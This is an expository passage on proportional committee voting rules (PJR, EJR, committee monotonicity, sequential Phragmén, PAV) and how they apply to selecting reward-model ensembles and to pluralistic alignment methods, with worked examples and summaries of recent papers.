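Any two voters who approve the same candidate deserve a representative. Two voters approve only a and two approve only c, so a and c must both win, which leaves two seats. If b lost, x, y and z would all have to win to leave at most one of b's supporters without a representative, so b must win too.

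One of the two voters who approve only c then also approves a and b. Candidate a now represents this voter, so c no longer has to win. The committee {a, x, y, z} now satisfies PJR+, and b is no longer guaranteed a seat, even though it has gained a supporter and lost none.

A rule could avoid this by returning only some of the PJR+ committees. To show that the two properties are compatible, someone would have to find a way to narrow down the committees that protects newly supported winners in every election.

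## Does enlarging the committee ever remove a group's representative?

Enlarging the committee can remove a group's representative under PAV and several other rules that choose the whole committee at once. In 1880 the chief clerk of the US census office noticed the same problem in the House of Representatives, where Alabama would get eight seats out of 299 but only seven out of 300.

A rule is committee monotone if raising the committee size from k to k + 1 adds a member and removes none. If committees tie, every winning committee of size k must be part of some winning committee of size k + 1, and every winning committee of size k + 1 must contain a winning committee of size k.

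### A second seat can cost the first winner its place

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus give an example with ten voters. Three approve a and b, three approve a and c, two approve only b, and two approve only c. Candidate a has six approvals, and b and c have five each. The committee {b, c} gives all ten voters a member they approve, while {a, b} and {a, c} each leave two voters without one. Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe's rule therefore elect {a} for one seat and {b, c} for two. PAV does the same, since {b, c} scores 10 points and {a, b} and {a, c} score 9.5 each.

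Nobody is worse off in this example, because all six supporters of a also approve b or c. If three more voters join, one approving only a, one only b and one only c, PAV still elects a for one seat, by seven approvals to six, and {b, c} for two, by 12 points to 11.5. But now the voter who approves only a loses their representative when the committee grows from one seat to two.

PJR allows this because one voter in thirteen is far below the quota. Enlarging the committee never lowers the minimum representation that PJR guarantees a cohesive group, because the quota n/k shrinks as k grows. As with added voters, a group can lose only representation above that minimum.

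The failure also requires overlapping ballots. If voters split into separate camps, each with enough candidates, PAV matches the D'Hondt method, which gives each new seat to the camp that would have the most voters per seat after receiving it. No camp loses a seat when the committee grows. With 50 direct and 40 cautious annotators, the first four places go to direct, cautious, direct and cautious models, in that order.

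### The conflict with perfect representation

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus state that no rule satisfies both perfect representation and committee monotonicity. Their proof uses six voters, who each approve a different pair made up of one candidate from {c1, c2, c3} and one from {c4, c5}. With two seats, each block has three voters, so c4 and c5 must win because only they have three supporters. With three seats, each block has two voters, and they assert that the committee must be {c1, c2, c3}.

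That last step is wrong because the committee {c1, c4, c5} also works. c1 represents its two supporters, and c4 and c5 each represent two of the remaining four. A rule could therefore keep c4 and c5 and add c1.

The theorem is still true, as a twelve-voter election constructed here shows.

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | x, a |
| 3 | x, b |
| 1 | y, a |
| 1 | y, b |
| 4 | y, c |

With two seats, each block needs six voters. Only x and y have that many supporters, so they must win. With three seats, each block needs four voters, and {a, b, c} provides perfect representation, so the rule must choose a committee that provides it. If x and y both stayed, the third member would be a, b or c, each of which has exactly four supporters and would need all of them. With a or b, only three voters would remain for x. With c, only two would remain for y. So x and y can't both keep their seats.

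In this example, PAV elects x and y for two seats and keeps both for three, because {x, y} plus any third candidate scores 14 points, while {a, b, c} scores 12.

### Why sequential Phragmén can satisfy both

A rule that fills seats one at a time is committee monotone if its picks don't depend on the final number of seats. Sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén and ordinary approval voting all have this property. The Method of Equal Shares doesn't pick this way. Each of the n voters starts with a budget of k/n, so the target size k affects every round.

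Proportionality seems to require knowing the target size, since the quota depends on it. Sequential Phragmén avoids the problem by paying voters gradually. The argument for PJR runs as follows:

1. All n voters together earn n per unit of time, and k seats cost k. The committee therefore can't fill up before time k/n.
2. By that time, a group of ℓn/k voters has earned at least ℓ.
3. Suppose fewer than ℓ committee members have any support in the group. Its members have then spent at most ℓ − 1, so they still hold at least 1.
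4. If they all approve ℓ candidates, at least one of those has no seat, and they can afford it. The rule must seat it unless the committee is already full. But a full committee at time k/n would mean that the voters had spent everything they earned, which contradicts step 3.

The argument holds for every committee size k, so the first three picks satisfy PJR for three seats and the first four satisfy it for four.

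PAV instead searches for the best committee from scratch at each size. The two inequalities that protect newcomers compare the same committees before and after the newcomers vote. They don't apply when the committee size changes, because the old committees are no longer the right size to be chosen.

### The maximin support method

*The Maximin Support Method* proposes another way to fill seats one at a time. Each voter has one unit of support to divide among the elected candidates they approve. Each round adds the candidate that makes the least-supported member's support as large as possible. Unlike sequential Phragmén, the method divides everyone's support again in every round. The paper lists house monotonicity (another name for committee monotonicity), population monotonicity and proportional representation among the method's properties.

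The method can satisfy only the weak form of support monotonicity, even though "population monotonicity" sounds like a full guarantee for added voters. The weak form holds, as it does under sequential PAV, because extra support for a set of winners can't delay the first seat that one of them wins.

An example constructed here shows that the strong form fails. There are three seats and 21 voters.

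| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 6 | p, s |
| 4 | p, q |
| 5 | q, r |
| 3 | r, s |
| 2 | s |
| 1 | r |

The first seat goes to s, which has eleven supporters. The second goes to q. Because q shares no supporters with s, adding it allows each member at least 9 units of support, compared with 8.5 if r is added and 7.5 if p is added. In the last round p beats r by 6.67 to 6.5, so the committee is {p, q, s}.

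Two newcomers then approve p and q. With twelve supporters, p wins the first seat. The second goes to r, which shares no supporters with p, by 9 to 8.5. The third goes to s, which beats q by 7.67 to 7. Adding the newcomers therefore makes q lose its seat, which can also happen under sequential Phragmén.

The rules that best protect members against added voters are therefore mostly not the ones that protect them against added seats.

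| Rule | Support monotonicity with added voters | Committee monotone | PJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | strong | no | yes |
| Chamberlin–Courant | strong | no | no |
| Max-Phragmén | weak | no | yes, with suitable tie-breaking |
| Monroe | neither | no | if k divides n |
| Sequential Phragmén | weak | yes | yes |
| Maximin support | weak | yes | yes |
| Reverse sequential PAV | strong | yes | no |
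| Approval voting | strong | yes | no |

Reverse sequential PAV comes closest to combining all three. It removes candidates one at a time, so each committee contains the next smaller one. But it fails even justified representation, as Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*.

### Is EJR possible too?

In 2019, Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus left open whether any rule satisfies both EJR and committee monotonicity. Aziz and colleagues still described PJR as the strongest standard known to be compatible with committee monotonicity on approval ballots. No answer seems to have been published since. Sequential Phragmén can violate EJR, although *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) cites evidence that such cases are rare.

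The two properties are compatible when voters approve parties, each of which can hold several seats. Brill, Gölz and colleagues, in *Approval-Based Apportionment*, proved this by splitting the problem in two. The first step turns approval ballots into party shares:

1. Find the party with the most supporters among the voters not yet assigned.
2. Assign all those supporters to it.
3. Repeat with the remaining voters and parties.

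The second step distributes seats according to those shares, for instance by D'Hondt. The shares don't depend on the number of seats, and D'Hondt never takes a seat away when the total grows, so the combined rule is committee monotone.

It also satisfies EJR. Consider a group of voters who all approve party p, and the first round in which any of them is assigned to a party. The party chosen in that round has at least as many supporters as p, and so at least as many as the group has members. D'Hondt gives that party at least its share of seats rounded down, which is at least the number the group is entitled to. Any group member assigned to the party therefore approves enough seats to satisfy EJR.

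On the ten-voter ballots, this procedure assigns six voters to a and two each to b and c. D'Hondt then gives both seats in a two-seat committee to a. Nobody loses a representative as the committee grows from one seat to two, but four voters still have none. The committee {b, c} would have satisfied everyone.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Approval-Based Apportionment*, Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026) prove that EJR and EJR+ are equivalent for parties, so the same rule also satisfies EJR+. They note that the equivalence fails when each candidate can hold only one seat, so the result gives little reason to expect the same for ordinary committees.

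A developer can sometimes treat reward models as parties, so one model can hold several places on the committee. A model that holds two of four places gets half the weight in the ensemble. The stronger guarantee is then available, provided the developer doesn't need four different models.

### Ranked ballots

When voters rank candidates, a common standard is proportionality for solid coalitions. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, though not necessarily in the same order. If the coalition has more than ℓn/(k + 1) members, the committee must include at least ℓ candidates from that set, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ.

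Aziz and colleagues proved that this standard is compatible with committee monotonicity. Their first method uses any rule that satisfies the standard to remove candidates one at a time. The rule chooses m − 1 of the m candidates, the one left out goes to the bottom of the ranking, and the process repeats with the rest. A coalition entitled to ℓ seats can lose candidates until only ℓ of them remain, and the rule must then keep them all.

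They also designed a direct method, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which works much like D'Hondt. Suppose three of five voters rank a, b and c above d. Two of them put a first and the third puts c first, while the other two voters put d first. The three-voter coalition has the strongest claim, and most of its members favour a, so a gets the first seat. That reduces the coalition's claim to 3/2, so the second seat goes to d, who has two supporters. The coalition's claim is then the strongest again, and c gets the third seat. On approval ballots, this rule satisfies PJR.

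Standards that extend approval-based guarantees to rankings are harder to meet. Rank-JR treats each voter's top r candidates as approved and requires JR for every r. The conflict can arise with only four voters, if each ranks a different candidate first and all rank x second.

- With two seats, x must win. Otherwise at least two voters would have neither of their top two candidates on the committee, although they agree on x and make up a full quota.
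- With four seats, each voter is a full quota and has a claim to their first choice. The four first choices fill the committee, and x loses its seat.

*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* finds a weaker standard that a ranking can meet at every committee size. For every r, the ranking's first r candidates must satisfy PJR+ when each voter approves their own top r. With four seats, this standard doesn't force x out, because it considers each voter's top four instead of only their first choice. But x must still be in the top two, which conflicts with proportionality for solid coalitions, where the top four must be the four first choices.

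### Leaderboards that represent more than one kind of user

A ranking is committee monotone because extending the top four to the top five removes nobody. The hard part is making every top k representative. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, published in June 2026, tries to do this for rankings of language models such as LMArena's, which come from users' comparisons of pairs of answers.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a requirement called local stability. For each k, at most 1/k of users may prefer any given model outside the top k to every model in it. The Bradley–Terry ranking violates this at k = 3 for the population described earlier, in which 60% of users rank six models in one order and 40% rank them in reverse. The 40% all prefer the sixth model to the top three, and 40% is more than a third.

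The method begins with a procedure for choosing a single committee. This procedure fills about half the places, then about half of those remaining, and so on, each time choosing for the users whom earlier picks served poorly. The share of poorly served users falls to about a quarter of its previous size in each round. Leaving sampling error aside, for any one model outside the committee, the users who might still prefer it make up at most 8/k of the population from the first round, 4/k from the second, 2/k from the third and so on, for a total of at most 16/k.

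A larger committee chosen this way may not include every member of a smaller one. To build a ranking, the method chooses separate committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lists their models in that order without repeats. The top k models then always include a complete committee with at least k/4 members. For example, the top fourteen always include the whole committee of four. Using a smaller committee multiplies the bound by another factor of four, to about 64/k for rankings.

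That bound is too loose to be useful for a short leaderboard, since 64/k is at least 100% of users until k exceeds 64. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments with simulated users based on LMArena data. Haghtalab and colleagues used twenty models and represented the population as a mixture of twenty groups, one for each of the largest prompt categories. They varied how much users differed within each group.

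| Variation within groups | Bradley–Terry ranking violates stability at |
|---|---|
| low | k = 4 and k = 5 |
| medium | k = 5 |
| high | no k |

The new method and a simpler version that adds one model at a time were both stable at every k in all three cases. The simpler version did slightly better, although it has no comparable guarantee. In one run, the new method sampled 39,080 simulated users, with a median of 24 comparisons each, while the simpler version sampled 74,150, with a median of five. Both methods need to choose which models each user compares, so a developer can't simply apply them to an existing set of votes.

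Local stability is also weaker than PJR in one respect, because it doesn't guarantee larger groups more representatives. Haghtalab and colleagues also considered proportionality for solid coalitions, but proved that comparisons among k models at a time can't reliably show whether a committee of k satisfies it.

### Adding one more model to a published set

Suppose a developer has published three reward models and wants to add a fourth. If the developer chose the first three with sequential Phragmén, they can run it for one more round and keep PJR without withdrawing any of the three. If they used PAV, the set of four with the highest PAV score may leave out one of the original models.

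Keeping every model as the set grows can rule out the best larger set. Aziz and colleagues discuss the objection that the best single choice may be a compromise in the centre, while the best pair may be one moderate on each side. They accept this drawback where the final number is uncertain. A travel site that shows ten hotels can't sensibly withdraw one when the user asks for ten more. A developer whose users already rely on a published model is in a similar position, but one who is still testing an ensemble internally can replace models freely.

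As the ensemble grows, a camp's share of it can also fall even if the camp keeps all its models. With 40 cautious and 50 direct annotators, D'Hondt gives the cautious camp one of two models, one of three, and then two of four. If the system picks a model uniformly at random for each request, the camp's share of requests falls from a half to a third and then returns to a half.

Committee monotonicity also assumes that the list of candidates stays the same, but a developer who enlarges an ensemble has often just trained a new model. Suppose two of six annotators approve models a and b, and the other four approve nothing on the list. The developer publishes a and b. Later, the developer trains d, which two of the four approve, and e, which the other two approve, and raises the number of places to three. The quota is now two annotators, so JR requires both d and e. Only one place is free, so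 the developer must either withdraw a or b, or violate JR by leaving two annotators without a model they approve.

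## How are small sets of reward models chosen when annotators disagree?

Researchers who want several reward models usually train them on annotators' comparisons rather than choose them by election, and each training method has its own goal. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works in this and neighbouring areas and found that the literature often mixes up three questions: how a model should handle disagreement, whose preferences it should reflect, and what evidence would show that it succeeds.

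The methods differ in whether they produce a set of reward models or a single chatbot, and in whether they keep track of who made each choice. An approval election needs that information, but the method most like choosing a committee discards it.

### Matching the split on every pair

Halpern and colleagues presented that method, pairwise calibration, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It treats each reward model in an ensemble as a weighted voter. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with about 70% of the total weight should score the preferred response higher.

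For a prompt x and responses y and y′, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that score y higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε.

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses the chatbot generates before this training. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that narrowly favours y counts the same as one that strongly favours it.

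The method uses the split on each pair but not the annotators' identities. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply and one person's preferences can change with context. The drawback, as before, is that very different populations can produce the same splits.

Suppose half the annotators rank three responses in the order b, a, c and the other half in the order c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward models with the orders a, b, c and c, b, a also split every pair evenly, so they are perfectly calibrated. But neither model ranks b first, as half the annotators do, and one ranks a first, which no annotator does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data isn't enough to determine how many people like each response best.

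### How many reward models are enough?

An ensemble with one accurate reward model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove by random sampling that a much smaller one exists. They draw k annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's reward model a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p of annotators prefers y, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since random draws achieve this on average, at least one draw must do as well.

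An ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, can therefore achieve an error of ε. However many annotators there are, 25 models are enough for an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points. The proof assumes that, for each annotator, some reward function can reproduce that annotator's choices.

This guarantee is weaker than a claim to a seat. Suppose an ensemble has five models and a camp with 20% of the annotators disagrees with everyone else on every pair. The camp makes up a full quota, so justified representation would give it a model if its members all approve one. Leaving it out gives a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1/20 = 0.05. The same calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that an ensemble of four or more models can meet the guarantee without representing a group that deserves one of them.

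Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even when there is only one prompt and the exact split on every pair is known. With m responses, some ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward models matches every split, so 46 models are enough for ten responses. But a fast method for finding them could also be used to check whether a given table of splits could come from any population of consistent rankings. Halpern and colleagues show that a fast check would solve the known hard problem of arranging the points of a network in a line so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

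### Removing extreme reward models

A calibrated ensemble may include a reward model that most annotators would find unacceptable. To detect such models, Halpern and colleagues compute a disagreement score, the probability that a reward model and a random annotator prefer different responses from a random pair. For a chosen number β of at least 2, a model is an outlier if its score exceeds

β × (the lowest score any reward model could achieve) + (β + 1)√ε.

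Outliers provably hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight. A developer can remove them all and still have an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The developer can identify them by comparing each model with the whole ensemble, without knowing the true splits.

The test measures unpopularity, though, and a minority's reward model may be unpopular without being harmful. If the 20% camp has a reward model with weight 0.2 and the majority has one with weight 0.8, the two together are perfectly calibrated. The majority model disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time, and the minority model 80% of the time. With β = 3, the cutoff is 60%, so the procedure removes the minority model. The calibration error rises only to 0.04, well below the theorem's limit of 0.25, but the camp loses the only model that suits it.

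### Training the ensemble in stages

Searching for all the reward models and weights at once would take too much computing, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time:

1. Train the first reward model to match the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. For every pair, subtract the share that the current ensemble predicts from the share observed.
3. Train another reward model on these differences, without changing the earlier models.
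4. Add it to the ensemble and recompute all the weights to minimise the squared error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble is large enough or stops improving on validation data.

If 70% of annotators prefer y and the first model favours y with a weight of 1, the difference is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second model towards y′. As in the sequential committee rules, each new member makes up for what the earlier ones miss. Unlike a committee seat, however, an earlier model's weight can shrink.

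Step 1 uses the split of annotators' votes on each pair, not just the majority label, so the method requires data in which several annotators judged the same pair. Four public datasets provided such data.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Average judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | people | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | people | 3.5 | 74% |
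| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | people | 7.6 | 84% |

For each dataset, Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open language model. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward model that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each pair. Such a model always sides with the majority, so its squared error is 0.09 on a pair that splits 70–30. On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four models beat this limit in all four datasets. The improvement levelled off around six models.

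For a single reward model, the benchmark considers only which response scores higher, although a Bradley–Terry model also outputs probabilities and could exactly match a 70–30 split among annotators on one pair. Ignoring the probabilities makes sense if the final training stage pushes the chatbot strongly towards the higher-scoring response, because they then hardly matter. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, even a calibrated ensemble may not produce chatbots whose answers follow the annotators' split.

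Having few judges per pair also makes the results noisier. If opinion is evenly divided and four people judge a pair, the squared difference between their observed split and the true one averages 0.0625. This noise raises every ensemble's expected error by the same amount, so it doesn't favour one ensemble over another, but it hides how close the best one comes to perfect calibration.

The researchers tested whether the reward models differed by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly, though least for Reddit TL;DR. In examples picked to illustrate the differences, the models' top-ranked answers varied mainly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, five models all ranked neutral answers highest, some stressing spiritual value and others historical evidence. An ensemble can therefore reproduce the splits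 among annotators better than a single model and still not give opposing camps the different answers they want.

### Building personal models from shared parts

Low-rank reward modelling does keep track of who made each choice. It learns a small number K of basic reward functions, called bases, and describes each annotator by K weights. Annotator n's personal reward model is

rₙ = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + ... + wₙₖvₖ,

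with K terms in all. If one basis rewards caution and another rewards brevity, for instance, someone who wants short, careful answers has a high weight on both. In practice the bases may have no such simple meaning. Training fits the bases and everyone's weights together, so as to make the annotators' observed choices as likely as possible.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman uses the personal models as a jury. The chatbot generates several responses to a prompt, each model in the jury ranks them, and a voting rule selects one. To add a new annotator, the developer keeps the bases fixed and fits only that person's K weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit them.

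A developer who keeps recruiting can limit the jury to people who joined in the last ω rounds. Freedman bounds the distance between the values of such a jury and those of the current population by the sum of three errors:

- the average error in the jurors' fitted weights
- the error from using a finite sample of people
- (ω − 1)δ/2, where δ is the most that the population's values can shift in one round

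A longer window usually provides a better sample, but more of its jurors reflect outdated values. With five rounds, the last term is 2δ. The bound represents each person by the best mix of the existing bases, so it leaves out anything those bases can't capture. If new annotators care about something that the original ones ignored, collecting more comparisons won't help until the developer learns a new basis.

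Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set six bases by hand rather than training them, one for each of six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and chose the mix of values for each century. Each annotator's weights came from their simulated choices. The fitted models ranked between 86% and 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true models.

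Juries of 30 then chose answers to three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting most often picked one answer, while Borda and Copeland most often picked another.

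Freedman chose jurors at random, with equal numbers from each century in the mixed juries, and mentions justified representation as a possible basis for future selection. The committee rules would fit this selection step. The jurors then vote for a single response to each prompt, so a group with a third of the jurors may still lose every vote.

### Giving each favourite its share of the answers

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* divides up a chatbot's answers instead of places in an ensemble. If 40% of annotators like a response best, the chatbot should give that response close to 40% of the time. Formally, population-proportional alignment requires that

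(probability of a response) / (share of annotators who rank it first) ≥ α

for every response that anyone ranks first. The best possible value of α is 1, and it can vary with the population. Ordinary reward-model training fails this badly if nothing holds the chatbot close to its starting point. With 51% of annotators on one side and 49% on the other, it always gives the first group's answer.

Like pairwise calibration, the method uses only how annotators split on each pair, so it can't observe first choices, but it can put an upper limit on each response's share of them. That share can't exceed the response's share of the votes in its worst head-to-head contest, because everyone who ranks it first votes for it in every contest. The method computes this limit, u, for each response and makes the probabilities proportional to u.

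In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators like the concise answer best and 40% the detailed one, the limits are 0.6 for concise, 0.4 for detailed and 0 for cautious. The chatbot therefore gives the concise answer 60% of the time and the detailed one 40%, whereas Bradley–Terry training favoured the detailed answer.

The method does worse when half the annotators rank the responses b, a, c and the other half rank them c, a, b. All three limits are then 1/2, so each response gets a probability of 1/3, including a, which no annotator ranks first. Each group's favourite gets only two-thirds of the group's proportional share of 1/2.

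No method that uses only pairwise splits can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of responses. If annotators split evenly on every pair, the method must give at least one response a probability of 1/M or less. Half the annotators may rank that response first while the other half hold exactly the reverse ranking. The first half then gets at most that fraction of its share, which is two-thirds for three responses and one-fifth for ten.

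The paper compares four methods on four conditions. Monotonicity requires that a response never become less likely when annotators rank it higher. Pareto efficiency requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the method favours the preferred one. The other two conditions are proportional alignment and a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

| Method | Monotone | Pareto efficient | Proportional | Limits manipulation | Needs only pairwise splits |
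|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training (Borda) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Nash learning | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| A random annotator's favourite | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The proposed method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes. Under the proposed method, a group with a share w of the annotators can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. This limit is loose, since a group with 40% of the annotators could raise its favourite's probability to 70% in the worst case.

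Proportionality also rules out always choosing a response that beats every other one by a majority. A developer can trade one aim against the other by multiplying each limit u by e^(βu), where a larger β concentrates the probability on widely supported responses. (This β has nothing to do with the one for outliers.)

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward-model training achieved a 78% win rate against a randomly chosen film, but its α was zero. The proposed method had a 60% win rate and an α of 0.49 at β = 0. As β increased, its win rate rose to 78% and its α fell to zero.

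Results for language models were less clear. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their method at β = 0 with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task | Win rate, proposed method | Win rate, direct optimisation | α, proposed method | α, direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
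| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The colour task used simulated annotators. In the style and expertise tasks, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and also sorted the finished model's answers into groups, which added noise to the measurement. Proportionality improved substantially for style but negligibly for expertise.

### Clusters and the worst-off group

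MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, clusters annotators with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each cluster. It then trains the chatbot to maximize the lowest of the clusters' expected rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that this can stop a majority from overshadowing a minority.

The max-min solution isn't proportional, because it ignores the size of each cluster. Suppose 90% of annotators want answer A, 10% want answer B, and each group's reward is the probability of getting its answer. The max-min solution gives each answer half the time, and would do the same if the groups were equal in size. The result also depends on how the developer draws the clusters, since splitting off a small group with unusual preferences can change which group's reward is lowest.

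The other method, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), places responses and annotators in the same abstract space and assumes that people prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. Each ideal point is a mix of K shared prototypes, so an annotator can fall between groups. For a new person, the method keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the mix, just as low-rank models keep their bases fixed.

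The method worked well when the researchers built disagreement into the data by adding colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups with different tastes. In the most divided version, their model predicted 95% of choices correctly, compared with 75% for a model that assumed everyone had the same taste.

Extra prototypes hardly helped on real judgments of Reddit summaries. Accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that the way developers collect data removes much of the disagreement. In one large image dataset, different people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. Annotators often follow strict guidelines, and developers may drop those who depart from the expected answers, so some views may never reach the data, and even a perfectly proportional method can't represent them.

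A later version of PAL appeared at a conference in 2025. Other researchers published low-rank reward modelling and a related method, reward factorisation, the same year. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, cites both. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models on individual users' preferences and found that they still struggled significantly.

### Turning comparisons into approvals

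The methods differ in how much of an approval election they already provide.

| Method | Aims to optimise | Knows about annotators | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibration | the match with each pair's split | the splits only | a few weighted reward models |
| Low-rank models with a jury | the fit to each person's choices, then a vote | who made each choice | personal reward models, then one response per prompt |
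| Population-proportional alignment | each favourite's share of the answers | the splits only | one chatbot |
| PAL | the fit to each person's choices | who made each choice | personal reward models |
| MaxMin-RLHF | the reward of the worst-off cluster | which cluster each person belongs to | one chatbot |

To hold an approval election, a developer would need a fixed pool of candidate reward models, which could be personal models, cluster models or the members of several trained ensembles. The developer would also need an approval threshold, such as agreement with at least 70% of a person's choices on held-out pairs. The pairs must be held out because a model trained on someone's choices will agree with those choices too easily. Once the ballots exist, PAV or any other committee rule can select k models.

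A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies a justified-representation rule to reward models or chatbot policies. Ranking compression, which has a PJR-like condition, is similar in theory. The nearest practical use is in online deliberation, where *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to pick a small set of participants' opinions and considers justified representation as a way to keep the selection from ignoring large groups.

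The 70% rule makes it possible to compare calibration with representation. In the example with the orders b, a, c and c, a, b, each annotator agrees with the closer of the two calibrated models on only two of the three pairs (67%), so nobody approves either model. If the pool also contains a model for each group's own order, the perfectly calibrated ensemble violates even justified representation.

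The choice of threshold can change which models win. Suppose the developer's 40 cautious and 50 direct annotators agree with five candidate models at the following invented rates.

| Reward model | Agreement, cautious camp | Agreement, direct camp |
|---|---|---|
| very cautious | 90% | 40% |
| mildly cautious | 78% | 62% |
| compromise | 72% | 74% |
| mildly direct | 55% | 80% |
| very direct | 35% | 92% |

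PAV then selects the following three models at each threshold.

| Threshold | Models PAV selects |
|---|---|
| 60% | mildly cautious, compromise, and either direct model |
| 70% | compromise, either cautious model and either direct model |
| 75% | both direct models and either cautious model |

The move from 70% to 75% removes the compromise model from everyone's ballot, and the larger camp then takes two of the three places.

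The same threshold can also be easier to meet in one dataset than in another. A model that always sides with the majority agrees with the average annotator 84% of the time in Reddit TL;DR but only 63% in MultiPref. A 70% threshold would therefore tend to count it as widely approved in the first dataset and widely rejected in the second. Easy pairs cause a similar problem within a dataset. If all annotators agree on 80% of the pairs, a model that matches them on those pairs meets the 70% threshold even if it disagrees with an annotator on all the others. A developer could avoid this by counting only pairs on which annotators disagree, but would then have fewer choices to count.

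Missing labels are also a problem, since most annotators judge only a small sample of pairs. With 20 held-out choices, a model whose true agreement with an annotator is 75% fails the 70% test about 21% of the time, and one whose true agreement is 60% passes about 25% of the time. With 100 choices, these error rates fall to about 10% and 2%.

Such errors weaken a group's claim to representation, because everyone in a cohesive group must approve the same models. If 40 cautious annotators each agree with a model 75% of the time, and each has 20 held-out choices, about 31 of them will approve it on average. That is just above the quota of 30, so the count may fall below it by chance. Representation may therefore depend on how many comparisons people completed as well as on what they want.

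Finally, approvals lose the strength of people's preferences, which comparisons already record poorly. Someone who slightly prefers a response makes the same choice as someone who finds the alternative harmful. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with one comparison per person, a population that barely cares can look the same as one divided between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two populations apart under some assumptions, and the time people take to answer also gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

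The threshold then discards more information, treating 71% agreement the same as 99%, and 69% the same as none. A model that disagrees with an annotator only on questions about medication can pass, while one that disagrees on many small matters of style does not. A developer could weight the most important comparisons more heavily before applying the threshold, but someone would have to decide which those are.

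## Do the same failures arise when annotators are added?

Nobody seems to have tested this on an ensemble of reward models, so most of this section applies the voting arguments to training and checks them on small invented datasets. The answer depends on what the training optimises. Minimising the total loss over all annotators protects newcomers much as PAV does, provided everyone judges the same pairs. Training in stages doesn't protect them, and neither does maximising the average score of the worst-off group.

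The nearest published test, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), concerns a single model. It defines a "participation alignment externality" as the change in one person's welfare when another person's data enters the training. The same measure, applied to a person's effect on themselves, would show whether they gain by taking part. The researchers estimated these effects for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses, but concentrated on how people affect one another. The estimates are also noisy. Those from two random halves of each annotator's comparisons had a correlation of only 0.39.

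### When training minimises a total loss

Suppose that a developer picks the ensemble M with the lowest total loss for the existing annotators, and picks M′ after some newcomers join. Write S for the existing annotators' total loss and T for the newcomers'. Each ensemble was the best of its time, so

S(M) ≤ S(M′)

S(M′) + T(M′) ≤ S(M) + T(M).

Adding these gives T(M′) ≤ T(M). The newcomers' total loss can't rise, for the same reason that their total score can't fall under PAV.

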